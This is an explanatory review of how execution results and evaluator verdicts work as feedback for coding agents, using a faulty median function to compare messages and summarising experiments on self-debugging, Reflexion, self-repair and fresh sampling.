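# Execution results and evaluator verdicts as feedback for coding agents

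## What can a coding agent be told about code that fails?

A coding agent is a language model that writes a program, receives messages about it and revises it, usually over several rounds. Some messages are execution results, which a tool reports after compiling or running the code, such as a compiler error, the output of a test or a stack trace. Others are evaluator verdicts, which are judgments by a person or another model that the code is wrong or good. Both kinds arrive as text in the same prompt, so a researcher can keep the faulty program fixed, swap one message for another and see what the model does next.

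### The feedback loop

Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvCodeWorld*, a test environment for conversational code generation, write one round of revision as

$$C_{t+1} = M(x;\ C_t;\ F_t)$$

where x is the task description, C_t the program at round t, F_t the feedback on that program (they use the letter Ω) and M the model. M carries no subscript. The model itself stays the same from round to round, so feedback can only work by changing the text that the model reads. The task and the old program are in that text as well. Even a nearly empty message therefore reaches a model that can reread both.

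The feedback F_t can combine several messages. In ConvCodeWorld it always includes compiler output, which is easy to produce and available everywhere. It may also include test results, with partial or full coverage, and comments from a simulated novice or expert. Tests and comments each have three options, including "none", which gives nine settings.

Feedback can also determine when a coding agent stops revising. In self-debugging, a model revises its own code after reading execution results, its own explanation of the code, or both. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023), the process ends when the feedback indicates that the program is correct or after a fixed number of rounds.

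### One function, two faults, six messages

Suppose the task asks for the median of a list of numbers, under the rules of Python's own library. The Python documentation's *statistics* page gives them: for an even count, average the two middle values; for empty data, raise a StatisticsError. The agent writes this:

```python
def median(numbers):
    ordered = sorted(numbers)
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
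```

The double slash divides and rounds down, and Python counts list positions from zero. For [1, 3, 5] the function correctly returns 3, the element at position 1. For [1, 2, 3, 4] it returns 3, the element at position 2, but the right answer is 2.5. An empty list has no position 0, so Python raises an IndexError.

Here are six messages that this function, or a version of it with a syntax slip, could draw.

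| Message | Does a fault exist? | Where? | Why? | What would repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler error: "expected ':'" | Yes | Line 1, roughly | A missing colon | Add the colon |
| Failing test: expected 2.5, got 3 | Yes, if the test is right | Only the input | Open | Only the target value |
| Stack trace for an empty list | A crash, yes | Line 3 | Index out of range | Open |
| "This is wrong" | Yes, if the evaluator is right | Open | Open | Open |
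| "This is good" (mistaken) | Wrongly denied | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| "For even lengths, average the two middle values" | Yes, if the evaluator is right | By implication | The even-length case | Given |

The compiler error comes from a version without the colon at the end of line 1. Python prints the file name, the line number, the line itself and a caret. Real Python's *Invalid Syntax in Python* notes that the caret marks the first place where the interpreter could not make sense of the text, which may not be where the mistake is. Han and colleagues classify compiler output as giving no guidance on the repair, which seems a little strict for a message like "expected ':'". But the message doesn't show whether the code computes medians correctly, because the code never ran. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) treats syntax and type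 errors, which block execution, as a separate stage of repair from logic errors, which only show up in tests. Once the colon is restored, the compiler reports no errors, even though both faults are still in the code.

A unit test is an input paired with the output that the program should give. Chen and colleagues write a set of tests as pairs (i_k, o_k), and a program P passes when P(i_k) = o_k for every k. In the format of their prompts, the failing test would look like this:

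```
Failed: assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5
Actual Result: 3
```

This is a counterexample, a legal input on which the program fails. It doesn't show which line is wrong, and the agent has to work out why the answer should be 2.5. That is the average of the two middle values, but also of all four, so an agent that removed the sorting and returned the arithmetic mean would pass this test. It would also pass both examples in the Python documentation, [1, 3, 5] and [1, 3, 5, 7], because evenly spaced numbers have the same mean and median. A list such as [1, 2, 3, 10] would reveal the mistake. Without such a test, the agent can rule out the mean only from the word "median" in the task description.

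The stack trace has the opposite strengths:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "median.py", line 5, in <module>
    median([])
  File "median.py", line 3, in median
    return ordered[len(ordered) // 2]
IndexError: list index out of range
```

A stack trace leads from the call to the line that failed, and its last line indicates what happened, according to the Python documentation. It doesn't show what the code was required to do. An agent could make the trace disappear by returning 0 for an empty list, but the function would still be wrong because the task calls for a StatisticsError. If the task guaranteed that lists are never empty, the same trace would not reveal a fault. For this reason, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, check that an input is legal before they count it as a counterexample.

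Some faults produce no stack trace. For example, the function wrongly returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] without raising an exception. In an overview of execution feedback, *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes pass-or-fail signals from the crash traces produced by fuzzers (programs that feed generated inputs to code in search of failures), because crash traces supply a concrete failing input. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes could find the crash on an empty list within seconds, but it would never flag the wrong results for even-length lists.

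"This is wrong" is a bare verdict, with no reason or detail. The standard wording in *FeedbackEval*, a benchmark for code repair (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is "The code is wrong. Please fix it." Even this message gives the agent useful information. Before receiving it, the agent might reasonably leave the program alone. Afterwards, it has reason to look for a fault. If the program is a three-line function that computes a median, a model that knows what a median is has few possible faults to consider. The message's second sentence goes beyond the verdict by telling the agent to revise the code.

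The reliability of a "wrong" verdict depends on its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has a 30% chance of being faulty. A true label of "wrong" raises that to 100%, because a true label is a verdict known to be correct from the benchmark's own tests (papers call it an oracle). If the verdict instead comes from an evaluator that calls 90% of faulty programs wrong but also 20% of correct ones, the chance of a fault rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. The same calculation works for any evaluator. If the program has two faults, even a true label doesn't show the agent which one led to the verdict, or that there are two.

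The mistaken "this is good" could come from a reviewer who tried [1, 3, 5], got 3 and was satisfied. It is worded the same as a deserved approval, so the agent cannot detect the error from the message. Under the stopping rule above, it also ends the loop with the code still wrong. Deng and colleagues make the same point about false acceptances (wrong code called correct). The opposite error, a false alarm, leads the agent to try to repair code that works.

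A critique is an evaluator's explanation in words of what is wrong, with or without a suggested fix. "For even lengths, average the two middle values" covers more of the problem than any other message in the table, but it omits the empty list, so an agent that follows it exactly will leave that fault in place. The critique also comes without proof, so the agent can either trust it or check it by running the code on an even-length list.

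### Source and detail are separate matters

Tools usually give detail and evaluators usually give opinions, but either an execution result or an evaluator verdict can be detailed or bare.

| | Bare verdict | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that ran the code | "Wrong answer" | Failed assertion with both values; stack trace |
| An evaluator | "This is wrong" | Critique |

Many tools return almost no information about a failure. Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, observe that execution often yields only a single pass-or-fail bit for an entire program. The official judges of programming contests run submissions on hidden inputs and, as Deng and colleagues describe, usually return only a verdict or a score. Lalonde and colleagues found that the checking scripts of one Java benchmark did the same, with no failing line or trace. They converted the scripts into tests for JUnit, Java's standard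 test framework, but even JUnit adds little when a failed assertion has no custom message. For the median function, pytest, a common Python framework, would report that 3 is not equal to 2.5, while a Java check that merely asserts that the comparison is true would report only that it was false.

Feedback about a failure can be more or less detailed. *Autogenesis* (2026) uses the programming site LeetCode as a judge and treats compilation errors, runtime failures, wrong answers and resource-limit violations as different signals for revision, without showing the agent a hidden test. For the median function, "runtime error" would hint at the empty list and "wrong answer" at the even-length case. Either two-word verdict narrows the search more than "this is wrong" does.

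Evaluators vary just as much, both in how much they write and in what they base it on. Dai and colleagues use a language model to simulate two reviewers, one that sees the reference solution (the benchmark's known correct program) and one that does not. Both give fluent advice, and the style of a critique may not reveal which reviewer wrote it. The simulated novice in ConvCodeWorld often just restates what the compiler or the tests reported, so the agent receives a tool's finding worded as an evaluator's feedback.

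The wording of a message can hide its source. In Chen and colleagues' "simple feedback" condition, the message is a single sentence on whether the code is right. When tests are available, they run them to choose the sentence but leave out the results, so a judgment based on execution reads like a reviewer's remark. Their "execution trace feedback" looks like tool output, but the language model writes the trace itself, step by step, without access to the program's real intermediate states.

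An LLM judge is a language model asked to assess code, usually without running it. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) presents this as a way to evaluate code without tests or a reference solution. Some judges do run code. The one Deng and colleagues trained can write and run its own tests in a sandbox (an isolated environment) before it returns a verdict, a diagnosis and, for most suspected failures, a small program that generates the failing input.

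A failing test already contains a verdict, because if P(i) differs from o for even one correct test, then P is wrong. Chen and colleagues' failing-test message also opens by stating that the translated program does not do the same thing as the original, but deleting that sentence would not remove the verdict. Nobody, however, can recover a test detail such as [1, 2, 3, 4] from the bare verdict "wrong". Comparing a failing test with a bare verdict therefore compares a verdict with detail to one without it. This comparison does not separate a message's informational content (what it adds about the fault beyond whether the code is right) from its evaluative valence (the approval or disapproval it expresses). Separating them requires an experiment that varies one and holds the other constant.

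### Coverage, hidden tests and scores

A passing test implies much less than a failing one. Test coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of its alternative paths, that the tests execute. The median function has no alternative paths, so a single test on [1, 3, 5] gives 100% coverage. That test passes and reveals neither fault. Han and colleagues credit full test coverage with locating faults precisely, but here that would be true only if the tests also included an even-length list and an empty one.

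Benchmarks use hidden tests, which the agent never sees, to decide whether its program counts as correct. This guards against programs that fit only the visible tests. On one set of Python problems with three tests each, Chen and colleagues put the first test in the prompt and hid the other two. An agent can also write its own tests, but these self-generated tests may have the wrong expected outputs.

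The usual score for writing code is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independently sampled programs passes all the tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the HumanEval benchmark, estimates it by drawing n programs per problem and counting the c that pass:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

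The fraction in the pass@k formula is the chance that k programs picked from the n generated are all wrong. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Many papers, including *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), report pass@1 from a single program per problem. That paper uses HumanEval+, which adds roughly 764 tests to each original problem to catch wrong programs that the original tests missed.

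Dai and colleagues define Repair@k as the pass rate after k rounds of repair. The k attempts are successive revisions with feedback in between, whereas pass@k counts independent attempts. Every program in a repair benchmark is also faulty to begin with. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 problems on the first attempt and, after one message about each failure, repairs 10 of the remaining 40. Its Repair@1 is 25%, while its pass@1 over all the problems has risen from 60% to 70%. ConvCodeWorld reports pass@1 at each turn, along with recall (the share of problems solved within ten turns) and mean reciprocal rank, in which a solution at turn k scores 1/k, so earlier solutions score higher.

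Repair@k is defined over a pool that contains no correct programs, so it cannot detect when a message leads an agent to break correct code.

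## How can an experiment separate what a message says from its judgment?

Education research splits feedback into two parts. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Decimal Skills and Feedback Generation in a Digital Learning Game* (2023) calls them verification, a plain "right" or "wrong", and elaboration, which justifies that judgment. A failing test delivers both. To measure the effect of each part separately, a researcher has to send the same agent one part without the other about the same faulty program.

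### Six arms on one faulty program

The table lists six arms (experimental conditions) for the median function, which returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] instead of 2.5. The repair rates are invented.

| Arm | What the agent reads about its program | Repaired (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | 20% |
| Bare verdict | "The code is wrong." | 28% |
| Neutral facts | "median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returned 3." | 32% |
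| Verdict plus facts | "The code is wrong. median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returned 3." | 44% |
| Verdict plus false facts | "The code is wrong. median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returned 1." | 24% |
| Fresh sampling at equal cost | Only the task, without the old program | 40% |

In the first five arms, the agent sees the task and the old program, and the prompt ends with the same request, "Return a final version." If the request were "Please fix it", even the agent in the no-message arm would learn that a fault exists.

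| Difference | Invented result | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict minus no message | 8 points | The verdict, without facts |
| Neutral facts minus no message | 12 points | The facts, without a verdict |
| Verdict plus facts minus bare verdict | 16 points | The facts, once the agent has the verdict |
| Verdict plus facts minus neutral facts | 12 points | The verdict, once the agent has the facts |
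| Verdict plus facts minus fresh sampling | 4 points | Whether feedback was worth its cost |

In this example, the verdict adds 8 points alone and 12 when the message also includes the facts. The 4-point difference is the interaction, which means the two parts help more together than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction could also be negative. A strong model that reads "returned 3" may infer that 3 is wrong, in which case adding the verdict doesn't help.

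The false-facts arm checks whether the agent uses the content of the message or just reacts to getting a longer one. The RLEF paper, about training code models on execution feedback, used random feedback for a similar purpose. True facts beat false ones by 20 points here, but only 16 of those points are a gain over the bare verdict. The other 4 are harm from the false facts, which send the agent after the wrong fault. Comparing true facts with a placebo, text of the same length and layout with nothing specific in it, would avoid counting that harm as a benefit of true facts.

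The neutral-facts arm is the hardest to build. It leaves out the expected output, because "expected 2.5, got 3" already contains a verdict. The choice of input can also reveal the verdict. If the researcher reports only failing inputs, every report implies a failure. Even an error message without comment can count as criticism. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, labels a user's turn as negative when the user pastes an error from running the assistant's solution, even if the user doesn't ask for a fix. A better design would draw valid inputs at random, so that some reports show correct behaviour, and use the same inputs in the verdict-plus-facts arm.

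The pool should also contain correct programs, with "The code is right" as their true verdict. Each arm then has two scores, the share of faulty programs it repairs and the share of correct programs it breaks.

### True labels that stop the loop

Many experiments use the true label to decide when to stop revising. Revision ends once a program is correct, so later rounds cannot break it. The gain then seems to come from the feedback, although part of it comes from the stopping rule.

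*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this on reasoning questions, with models that are now several generations old. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the researchers checked each answer against the benchmark's solution and stopped as soon as it was right. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

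| Model and benchmark | First answer | Two rounds, true label stops the loop | Two rounds, no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Suppose a model revises its answers once. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, g the share of all questions that go from wrong to right, and h the share that go from right to wrong. Without labels, the new accuracy is A + g − h. With labels, it is A + g, because correct answers are not revised. Accuracy with labels can therefore only rise or stay the same, however poorly the model reviews its own work.

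CommonSenseQA shows how little the review may contribute. Each question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, someone who guessed at random among the remaining four, and stopped when told the answer was right, would solve half of these questions within two tries. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached. Guessing gains much less on programs, which don't come with five options, but h disappears from the sum in the same way whenever a test suite ends the loop.

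Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, show how large h can get. They had GPT-4 judge its own attempts at colouring the points of a graph so that no two connected points share a colour. Accuracy fell from 16% for a single answer to 2% with this loop. In a separate check, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded most of its correct answers.

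*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes a related weakness in coding agents called over-compliance, in which an agent keeps modifying code when no change is warranted. An experiment that stops at the first correct program cannot detect this. The remedy is to run every arm, including the no-message arm, for the same number of rounds, or at least to apply the same stopping rule to all of them.

### Second attempts without feedback

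Agents repair some faulty programs simply because they look at them again. A study that starts from faulty programs and reports how many were repaired after feedback credits the feedback with these repairs too. Only a no-message arm, in which the agent tries again without feedback, can show how many such repairs there are. FeedbackEval, the repair benchmark by Dai and colleagues, lacks one.

A model can fix many errors without feedback. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had a model plant errors in strong answers to 500 hard questions on software, mathematics and logic, in four ways. Gemini 3 Flash resolved 95.6% of the planted errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B resolved 77.9% and 42.7%. Feedback therefore raised the success rate by about 9 points in the larger model and 35 in the smaller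 one, far less than the rates with feedback alone would suggest.

These no-message rates are probably high because of how the faults arose. A planted error is a small slip in an otherwise sound answer, so a careful second reading can catch it. A model's own errors are likely to be harder for it to correct, since whatever misled it the first time is still there. Dai and colleagues use both kinds, asking a model to mutate correct solutions and also collecting programs that a model got wrong unaided.

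Don-Yehiya and colleagues also give a reason to score the arms with hidden tests. They had a stronger model choose between two revisions. For planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash resolved only with feedback, this judge chose the resolved version just 54.6% of the time. A study that relied on such a judge could find little benefit from feedback even when it helps.

### Fresh sampling at equal cost

A model can also retry a problem from scratch. Stechly and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4's judgment with a sound verifier, a program that always judges correctly whether an answer is right. They varied how much feedback the verifier gave the model over up to 15 rounds, on 100 problems per task. In the sampling arms, the model saw only the original question each time, with no history or feedback, until the verifier accepted an answer.

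| Task | One answer | "Wrong" only | First error | All errors | 15 samples | 25 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (reach 24 from four numbers) | 5% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to stack blocks) | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld (the same with disguised words) | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

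Stechly and colleagues conclude that the amount of feedback made very little difference and that most of the gain came from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. That holds for three of the four tasks. With 100 problems, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between 36% and 38% is within noise. The exception is Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. That gain is well beyond noise, and 87% is well above the accuracy achieved with even 25 fresh samples.

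Blocksworld may also be the task most like debugging. Its message identifies the failed action and the unmet precondition, which resembles a stack trace more than "1+1+4+6=12 not 24" does. But the same kind of message brought no gain in Mystery Blocksworld, so the detail may only help a model that already understands the domain. GPT-4 is also an old model, and puzzles are weak evidence about code.

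The design also leaves out three of the six arms. The model never receives facts without a verdict, never receives false facts, and never revises its old answer without being told that the answer failed. The table therefore shows what facts add to a true verdict, but not what the verdict adds.

Comparing feedback with fresh sampling at equal compute requires counting prompt tokens (the units in which models read text), because each prompt in the feedback arms contains all the earlier attempts and their messages. If an attempt and its message take m tokens, the prompts over n rounds contain m·n(n−1)/2 extra tokens, which for 15 rounds is 105m. Fresh samples don't need these extra tokens, so 25 of them can use fewer tokens than 15 rounds of feedback. Huang and colleagues made a simpler comparison, by number of responses. After nine responses, models debating each other's answers scored 83.0%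 on school mathematics, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Among experiments on code, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) comes closest to the six arms. It cites an earlier finding by Olausson and colleagues that extra independent samples beat self-repair once the compute used by each is taken into account. İşcan tested three small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 290 hard cases, each a task on which a model had already failed the visible tests eight times. Every arm produced four new programs per case, and a case counted as solved if at least one passed both the visible and the hidden tests.

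| What the model saw | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The task only (fresh sampling) | 26 |
| Its failing code | 8 |
| Its failing code and generic bullet points (placebo) | 11 |
| Its failing code and facts from running it | 26 |

The counts of 8 and 11 follow from the differences İşcan reports. Showing these models their own failing code made them do worse than starting over, and adding facts only made up the difference. Because all arms used the same cases, two arms can be compared on the cases where their results differed. The arm with facts did better than the arm with only failing code in 21 of these cases and worse in 3. If the two arms were equally good, that split would be as unlikely as 21 heads in 24 coin tosses.

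The model receives the same notice of failure in the facts arm and the placebo arm, so the difference of 15 cases estimates what the facts add beyond that notice. The estimate is fragile because the difference reversed in a small separate sample, and the strongest kinds of content only tied with a placebo in later follow-ups. İşcan also equalised the models' output tokens but not their input tokens. It is unclear how far these results apply to larger models.

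### Reviewers who know the answer

A simulated reviewer who has read the reference solution can reveal parts of it in the feedback. A good result for the simulated expert of Dai and colleagues may therefore mean either that the diagnosis helped or that the answer leaked. The problem is worse in the work of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, where the model that plants each error also writes the feedback on it. For the median function, "average the two middle values" is a fair critique that also gives away most of the missing code.

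Feedback can leak information even without a reference solution, by supplying a requirement that the task description left out. Huang and colleagues found this in an earlier experiment on self-correction, where a model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not make clear that the text had to include all of them, and the feedback pointed out the missing ones. Coverage of the concepts rose from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the word "ALL" in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% on its first attempt, and self-correction then lowered that to 75.1%.

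The coding equivalent is a task description that never mentions even-length lists. A failing test with the expected value 2.5 would then help partly by supplying the missing requirement. Researchers can prevent this by putting every requirement in the first prompt. To detect critiques that leak the answer, they could give the critique to an agent that has the task but not the faulty program. If that agent improves as much as the agent revising the program, the critique is helping by hinting at the solution rather than by diagnosing the fault.

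### Longer messages

A critique differs from "This is wrong" in length, layout, vocabulary and how many things it gives the agent to consider, and any of these could change the next attempt. Liu, Tomori and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback as an Interface*, tested several of these differences in machine translation. One model scored a translation and commented on it. A second model rewrote the comment but kept its score, main issue and recommendation. The original translator then revised the translation.

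Translations scored higher after compact feedback than after longer, detailed feedback in all 42 combinations of translator and language direction. The averages on a 100-point automatic quality scale were 83.30 and 80.67. The original translations averaged 83.46, so the extra detail mostly made the translations worse. Length alone may not be the cause, because within each condition longer comments did no worse than shorter ones. However, Liu and colleagues did not compare compact and detailed feedback of equal length, so they cannot rule it out.

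The translation result shows that a detailed message can do worse than a brief one that makes the same judgment. It gives no reason to expect that stack traces hurt coding agents, because translation has no equivalent of a counterexample. If an experiment on code finds critiques no better than bare verdicts, distracting text might be cancelling out the benefit of useful facts, and only a placebo of matching length would reveal this.

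### Praise and blame with the facts held fixed

The six arms still don't separate the information that a fault exists from disapproval, because "The code is wrong" conveys both. Separating them requires messages that give the same verdict and the same facts in different tones. One message could be "Thanks for this. median([1, 2, 3, 4]) returns 3 and should return 2.5", and the other could replace "Thanks for this" with "This is careless work". The wording needs care because "Nearly there", for example, would be praise but would also suggest that the fault is small.

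Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies the praise or blame in feedback on a program while keeping the facts fixed. Searches of arXiv for work from 2025 and 2026 found none.

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on translations, across seven models. Revisions scored about the same after feedback in a positive tone (81.78) as after a negative tone (81.69), and higher after a neutral tone (83.50). The advantage of neutral wording is hard to trust, because in another check, rewriting comments while staying close to their original wording lowered scores by 1.87 points, more than either gap. The rewriting model also did not reliably change tone without changing content. Only 7 of 12 sampled negative rewrites strictly preserved the original judgment, and one turned a comment with a score of 95 out of 100 into a broadly unfavourable one.

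Two other studies vary the tone of the initial request, before there is any program to judge. *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* (Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tests five open-weight models on coding tasks preceded by flattery, threats and other forms of persuasion. Prompts that stressed urgency were associated with less correct and less secure code. But the threatening prompt also demands work "to the highest possible standard", so it changes the request as well as the tone. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy varied little with tone, averaging 88.70% for polite prompts, 89.04% for rude ones and 88.72% for threatening ones, while rude prompts used about 12% fewer tokens than polite ones. If tone has as small an effect on accuracy in feedback on code, an experiment would need thousands of programs to detect it.

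## What did the first self-debugging studies find?

None of the studies that made self-debugging popular in 2023 ran all six arms, but three tested parts of the design. Chen and colleagues compared a bare verdict with test results. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) removed the tests and the written diagnosis in turn. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repair with fresh sampling at the same compute budget. The three studies mainly used Codex, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, StarCoder and Code Llama, which are now several generations old, so the scores below don't represent current models.

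### How far a bare verdict went

One turn of self-debugging has up to three steps. In the generation step, the model writes a program. In the explanation step, it describes the program in words or writes out a prediction of what happens when the program runs. In the feedback step, a message about the program's correctness is added to the prompt, and the model tries again. The prompt also contains worked examples of these steps. Chen and colleagues allowed up to ten turns, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

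Two of their datasets come with tests. The TransCoder task is to translate 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests for each function. MBPP has 500 short Python problems, each with one visible test and two hidden ones. "Simple feedback" is the one-sentence verdict, which on these two datasets is based on the available tests.

| Dataset and model | First attempt | Simple feedback | Test results | Test results and explanation | Simple feedback's share of the test-result gain |
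|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransCoder, Codex | 80.4% | 89.3% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 79% |
| TransCoder, GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 69% |
| TransCoder, GPT-4 | 77.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 31% |
| TransCoder, StarCoder | 70.0% | 72.9% | 76.4% | 76.6% | 45% |
| MBPP, Codex | 61.4% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 69.8% | 85% |
| MBPP, GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 70.8% | 72.2% | 74.2% | 70% |
| MBPP, GPT-4 | 72.8% | 78.8% | 80.6% | 80.4% | 77% |
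| MBPP, StarCoder | 47.2% | 50.6% | 52.2% | 52.2% | 68% |

The last column, calculated from the reported scores, shows the gain from the single sentence as a percentage of the gain from the test results. For Codex on TransCoder, the sentence added 8.9 points and the test results added 11.2, so the figure is 79%. Summed over the four models, it is 55% on TransCoder and 76% on MBPP.

That is a lot for a message with no detail, but the task description already included all ten TransCoder tests and the visible MBPP test, so a model told that its code was wrong could look up the expected outputs. Feedback with test results also showed which test had failed and what the program had done. On MBPP, this added only 6 to 9 solved problems out of 500, depending on the model. The exception was GPT-4 on TransCoder, which solved about 44 more problems out of 560. Over 30% of the successful repairs on TransCoder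 dealt with differences between the two programming languages, and Chen and colleagues note that running the code makes these easier to see.

The shares in the table probably overstate the effect of the verdict itself. The study had no arm in which the model tried again without a message. On TransCoder, revision also stopped once a program passed every test, so the score could not fall. The model always picked its most likely next token, so an unchanged prompt would have produced the same program again. Some of the gain from "wrong" may therefore come simply from getting the model to write something different.

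Adding the model's own explanation to the test results changed scores by only −0.2 to +2.0 points. The comparison on MBPP was slightly unfair to explanations, because their longer prompts had room for only three worked examples, while the others had six. Asking the model to imagine an execution trace was riskier. For Codex on TransCoder, it lowered the score from 91.6% to 87.9%, below the 89.3% for the bare sentence.

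### When the model had to judge itself

For the third dataset, Spider, the models wrote database queries in SQL and had no tests, so they had to judge for themselves whether a query was right. Codex stayed at 81.3% with simple feedback, because it could not reliably tell right queries from wrong ones, but reached 84.1% with explanations. The other three models gained at most 1.1 points with either kind of feedback.

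Spider's "explanation" condition also included an execution result. The researchers ran the query and showed the model the returned table, cut to two rows if it was longer. They gave no expected table, so the model received a fact without a verdict, as in the neutral-facts arm. One worked example asks for customers who have both an "On Road" and a "Shipped" order. The first query joins the two conditions with OR, and the explanation shows that this doesn't match the question. The second uses AND and returns an empty table, since no single order can have both statuses. The third query, which intersects two lists of customers, is correct. Because the table and the explanation always came together, the results don't show how much each contributed to Codex's 2.8-point gain.

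Chen and colleagues also repeated the other two experiments without running any tests. The feedback was still a sentence stating that the code was right or wrong, but the model had to decide which by itself.

| | Codex | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, first attempt | 61.4% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| MBPP, model judges alone | 57.6% | 68.2% | 76.0% |
| MBPP, tests inform the verdict | 68.2% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
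| TransCoder, first attempt | 80.4% | 89.1% | 77.3% |
| TransCoder, model judges alone | 83.4% | 89.1% | 78.2% |
| TransCoder, tests inform the verdict | 89.3% | 91.6% | 80.9% |

On MBPP, Codex scored 10.6 points lower when it judged its own code than when the verdict came from running tests, and its own judgment left it below the score of its first attempt. GPT-3.5 gained nothing on TransCoder when it judged its own code, which Chen and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in its first answers. Much of the apparent effect of a bare verdict therefore depends on the verdict being reliable.

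### Removing the tests or the reflection

In Reflexion, one model writes a program and an evaluator checks it. If the program fails, another model writes a short reflection on what went wrong, which goes into the prompt for the next attempt. For code, the evaluator runs up to six tests that the model wrote itself, so the verdict can be wrong.

Shinn and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 50 of the hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust. They compared the plain model, the full system, and the system with each of its two parts removed in turn, so the results form a two-by-two table.

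| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% (30 problems) | 52% (26 problems) |
| With tests | 60% (30 problems) | 68% (34 problems) |

Tests alone brought no gain, reflection alone lowered the number of problems solved by four, and the two together raised it by four. This is a large positive interaction in the terms of the six-arm design, since the effect of reflection differed by eight problems, or 16 percentage points, depending on whether the model had test results to reflect on.

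The stopping rule partly explains the size of that interaction. The top-left cell is a single attempt. In the top-right cell, the agent had no tests to show when it was finished, so it had to keep revising and damaged programs that were already correct. The tests supplied a verdict, some facts and a signal to stop, and the effects of these three can't be separated using the table.

Fifty problems are also too few for firm conclusions. Even in the most favourable case, where the full system solved everything that the version without reflection solved plus four more, a 4 to 0 split in either direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The evidence for a difference between reflecting with and without tests is stronger, because the net difference is eight problems.

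The zero in the bottom-left cell surprised Shinn and colleagues, because the Rust compiler gives long and helpful error messages. They report that the tests and the compiler caught the errors but that the repairs were not based on them. They conclude that debugging without reflection is ineffective on harder tasks. That seems too broad, because the same model gained 11.5 points on TransCoder from test results without any explanation, although those problems were easier and the tests came with the benchmark. The benefit of reflection also depends on the model. With StarChat-beta, a much weaker model, the full system scored 26% on HumanEval in Python, the same as the model alone.

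### Repair trees and equal budgets

Neither study compared its feedback messages with fresh samples on every task using equal compute. Chen and colleagues reported that on Spider, self-debugging one program matched a baseline that drew 16 samples. But that baseline chose one answer by majority vote over the samples' results, so it could miss a correct query among the 16.

Olausson and colleagues made the cost comparison their main subject. They describe self-repair as a tree. The task is the root, and n_p initial programs branch from it. If none passes all the tests, each failed program gets n_f explanations of its error message, and each explanation leads to n_r repaired programs. The whole tree then contains

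$$k = n_p + n_p\,n_f\,n_r$$

programs, and the control is pass@k for the same number of fresh samples.

They tested GPT-4 on 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges. When GPT-4 wrote ten first attempts and one repair of each, the resulting 20 programs reached 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh samples. When it wrote two first attempts and ten repairs of each, the resulting 22 programs reached 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh samples. If fresh sampling had solved 60% of the problems in both cases, the runs with repair would have solved about 63% and 58%.

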